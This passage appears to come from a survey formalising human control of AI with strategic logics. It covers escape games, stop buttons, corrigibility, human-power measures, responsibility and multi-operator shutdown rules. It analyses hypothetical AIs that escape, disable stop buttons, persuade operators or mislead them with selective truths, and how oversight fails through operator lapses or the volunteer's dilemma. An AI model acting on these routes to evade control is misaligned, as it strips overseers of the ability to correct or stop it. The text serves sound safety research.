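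Even if the AI cannot force an escape, the operator may be unable to prevent one, as the original game with two gates showed. An escape may also happen when she could have prevented it, as when the AI leaves while she waits in the running game. Wang makes the same point about AI safety, noting that a system that cannot guarantee harm may still be involved in it. Only ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬escaped rules out every escape, whatever anyone does.

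*Beyond Ability* (Wang, 2026) proposes a stronger condition called *full inability*, which holds when a coalition can force neither φ nor ¬φ. The table applies this condition to the next state of the running game.

| Next state | Operator | AI |
|---|---|---|
| stopped | can force it and can prevent it | can do neither |
| escaped | can only prevent it | can only prevent it |
| running | can only prevent it | can only prevent it |

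Full inability is the right condition for the stop button, since the AI should be able neither to press it nor to block it. Wang proves that if one coalition can force φ and can also force ¬φ, everyone else is fully unable with respect to φ. A designer therefore only has to check that the operator can ensure that the button is pressed and can also ensure that it is not.

Full inability, where an AI can guarantee neither an outcome nor its absence, is the wrong condition for harm itself. Wang suggests that a secure sandbox may require it for breaches, because an AI that can guarantee that there is no breach might use this as leverage. But if a breach is impossible, every coalition can trivially guarantee that there is none, so a perfect sandbox fails the condition. The AI has this leverage only if people need its help to prevent a breach, so the condition to check is that the operator can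 prevent a breach without the AI.

Wang also measures a system's robustness by the size of the smallest coalition that is not fully unable. If five AI reviewers approve payments by majority vote, this size is three. If a payment needs four votes, the size is two, because two reviewers can block a payment, though four are needed to force one through. The four-vote rule is safer when only unauthorised payments are harmful, but it scores lower on this measure.

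### Control as a disposition of the AI

An operator's ability in ATL does not depend on what the AI is like. Another approach bases control on the AI itself being *corrigible*, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates five criteria by Soares and colleagues. A corrigible agent shuts down when asked, does not stop people from pressing the shutdown button, does not try to get itself shut down, builds only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise pursues its normal goal.

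Human control can be far from an ability, as in Overman and Bayati's game. In each round, the AI either acts by itself ("plays") or asks, while the human either trusts it or oversees it.

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **AI plays** | the AI's action goes ahead | the AI's action goes ahead |
| **AI asks** | the AI's action goes ahead | the human may replace the action or shut the system down |

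In Overman and Bayati's game, the human cannot ensure a correction, because the AI may choose to play (act without asking the human). Under the ATL definition, the human therefore has no control over the AI. Overman and Bayati designed the game this way to represent settings where forced intervention is too costly or infeasible, and they note that safety in those settings relies on corrigibility.

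Strategy Logic can express the disposition by binding the AI to the strategy y that it actually follows. The formula ∃x (human, x)(AI, y) X corrected is true if y always asks and false if y always plays.

Overman and Bayati give conditions under which an AI has a reason to ask, because it would lose by switching from asking to playing in a state whenever the human would lose by that switch. They consider *Markov potential games*, in which a single function changes by exactly as much as any player's payoff does when that player alone changes its behaviour. If the AI makes the switch and does not lose by it, the function does not fall. The human's payoff is this function plus a term that depends only on the AI's behaviour, and they assume that this term does not fall when the AI asks less, so the human does not lose either.

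The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the AI and the human the same reward. But the theorem is then trivial, because whatever is better for the AI is better for the human by definition. The theorem also assumes that a trained AI pursues that reward, and ensuring this is the difficult part.

They also prove that, with a shared reward that penalises unsafe actions, asking and overseeing, some safe way of playing uses the least oversight, provided a safe way exists. If each correction reduces performance on the original task by at most ε, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each round relative to the one before. With γ = 0.99, this is 100ε. The bound does not help if the only correction is a shutdown, unless shutting down is nearly as good as continuing.

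In their main test, Overman and Bayati fine-tuned a language model with about 30 billion parameters twice, once as the AI and once as the "human". The tasks involved tools such as smart locks and payment services, with instructions that left out something important. After training, the AI asked at 99.4% of risky points and the "human" oversaw 99.8% of them. At safe points, the rates were 3.9% and 2.7%. If the two models' lapses are independent, about one in 125 risky points goes without a correction. The test shows that two models with the same reward can learn when to involve each other, but it is not evidence about real people or about an AI with a different aim.

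Nayebi instead builds the disposition into the AI's objective, which ranks deference, keeping the off switch usable, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself, in that order. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can outweigh a failure to defer. In a one-round game, the AI can act at once, wait for the human's decision or switch itself off. The deference term gives +1 for waiting and −1 for anything else, so the best policy is always to wait.

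Nayebi also proves that a corrigible AI can make people worse off on average, and that a beneficial AI can fail to be corrigible. To show that people benefit, Nayebi has to assume a *vigilant* human, who switches the AI off whenever this is the better choice given what she knows. ATL has a similar gap, since an operator who has a winning strategy may not follow it.

With several AI agents, corrigibility can also depend on what they expect of each other and of the human. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) study games in which two agents can each act or ask for supervision, and call a game corrigible if its only Nash equilibrium is for both agents to ask.

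In one example, two robots have the same payoffs but do not know which of two payoff tables applies. They believe that the supervisor picks the best option for them with probability p and the worst otherwise. If both tables are equally likely, the payoffs imply that both robots ask the supervisor when p is above 2/3 and neither asks when p is below 2/3. In another example, an agent can become more willing to ask as the supervisor becomes less rational. An overseer whose control depends on the robots' beliefs about her can lose it without doing anything, because those beliefs can change.

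Whether to rely on humans' ability to control an AI or on the AI's disposition to accept control depends partly on what we can check. Relying on the disposition requires knowledge of the AI. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent an attacker might have modified, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility, although the question becomes tractable over a limited number of steps. An ability guarantee still holds if an attacker has modified the agent, unless the attacker has given it an action that the model leaves out.

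### Control as human power

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, question whether control *of AI* is what matters. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Their example is a farmer who cannot cook, and so goes hungry despite a great harvest. On this view, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, for instance if AI disrupts the food supply. They might also keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI systems.

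Parts of human control translate well into strategic logic. Chin and colleagues require a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, much as the operator must notice an escape attempt and stop it in time. But ATL has no counterpart to setting goals, because the modeller writes the goal into the formula. If an AI persuades the operator never to want to stop it, the truth of ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩X stopped does not change.

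Heitzig and Potham proposed in 2025 that AI systems should aim to increase a numerical measure of human power. The measure covers a wide range of possible human goals, allows for limited human rationality, and penalizes risk and inequality between people. One advantage of a number is that it can show how much power people have, whereas plain ATL can only state whether they have a given ability.

However, a single number allows trade-offs. Suppose we add up a person's chances of achieving ten goals, one of which is to stop the AI. If every chance is 0.5, the total is 5. If an AI raises the other nine chances to 0.9 and disables the stop button, the total rises to 8.1. Heitzig and Potham's measure is more elaborate than this sum, but a designer who wants to rule out that trade still needs a separate requirement, such as ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩X stopped.

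### Responsiveness to reasons and responsibility

*Meaningful human control* is a third alternative, prominent in debates about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven gave it two conditions in 2018. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. *Tracing* requires that we can trace what the system does to at least one person in the chain of design and use who has a proper moral understanding of it.

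A stop button is neither necessary nor sufficient for tracking. If a child walks onto a building site and a digger keeps working, the digger fails to respond to an obvious reason to stop, even if its operator could stop it. A digger that always reacted correctly could satisfy the tracking condition without a stop button.

Strategic logic can express more about tracing. Bulling and Dastani proposed in 2013 that a group is responsible for an outcome if it can prevent that outcome. In the running game, the operator and the AI are therefore each responsible for an escape, since either could have prevented it. In the game with two gates and one AI, neither could have ensured alone that no escape happened, so they are responsible only together. The AI is not responsible by itself because the game gives it no option of staying put. If we add that option, the AI becomes responsible, which seems right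 for an AI that kept trying the gates.

Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues added knowledge to accounts of responsibility in 2019. If responsibility requires subjective ability, an operator who did not know the stop code is not responsible. That seems right, but it leaves the AI as the only responsible agent. Tracing would then fail, because it requires a responsible person.

A designer can check for such gaps in advance. With ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩ read as subjective ability, the formula

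⟨⟨∅⟩⟩(F escaped → F ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩G ¬escaped)

means that on every run that ends in escape, there was a moment when the operator knew how to prevent it. It is true in the running game and false in the version with a hidden code. This covers only part of tracing, since a person may know which button to press without understanding what the system might do to others.

### Abilities that nobody uses

The most obvious objection to defining control as an ability is that people don't always use their abilities. One reply is to check a particular procedure. If z is the operator's written instructions, then

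∀y (operator, z)(AI, y) G ¬escaped

means that the AI never escapes if she follows them, whatever it does. Whether she follows them is a question about people, which the model cannot answer. If she misses one escape attempt in 100, and the AI gets 100 independent attempts because somebody restarts it after each stop, it escapes with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Her error rate may also rise if years of good behaviour make her trust the system. The company could measure it by staging escape attempts without telling her.

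Persuasion is harder to deal with. In ATL, an argument cannot remove any of the operator's options, so she can always refuse, however persuasive the AI is. Nayebi's truthfulness objective helps only a little, because it penalises false statements but not silence, and an AI could still mislead her by choosing which truths to tell. A cautious modeller can instead count a persuaded operator as part of the AI's coalition. With several operators, the requirement would then be that if any one of them does what the AI wants, the others can still prevent an escape.

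### Which humans?

In the claim "humans can stop the AI", "humans" usually refers to a coalition, whose members may disagree. Chin and colleagues count a group's failure to "come together" to choose goals as one way of losing control. The table shows what three operators can do about a shutdown in the next round under different rules.

| Rule for a shutdown | One operator | Two operators | All three |
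|---|---|---|---|
| Any one is enough | can force it | can force it | can force or prevent it |
| Two must agree | neither | can force or prevent it | can force or prevent it |
| All three must agree | can prevent it | can prevent it | can force or prevent it |

The formula ⟨⟨all three⟩⟩X stopped is true under every rule, so it doesn't distinguish them. An AI trying to avoid being stopped has to persuade only one operator under the last rule, but all three under the first. However, the first rule also lets a single mistaken or malicious operator shut down a useful system.

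The first rule has a less obvious weakness. Each extra operator can stop the system alone, but also makes it more likely that nobody will. Suppose the AI is about to do something that would cause each operator a loss of 4, and whoever stops it loses 1, for example by being blamed for a false alarm. A single operator would stop it, but when there are several, each hopes that somebody else will. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. In the equilibrium where all operators behave alike, each waits with a probability that makes the expected loss from waiting equal to the loss from stopping. With two operators, this probability is 1/4, so nobody stops the system 1 time in 16. With three, it is 1/2, so nobody stops it 1 time in 8.
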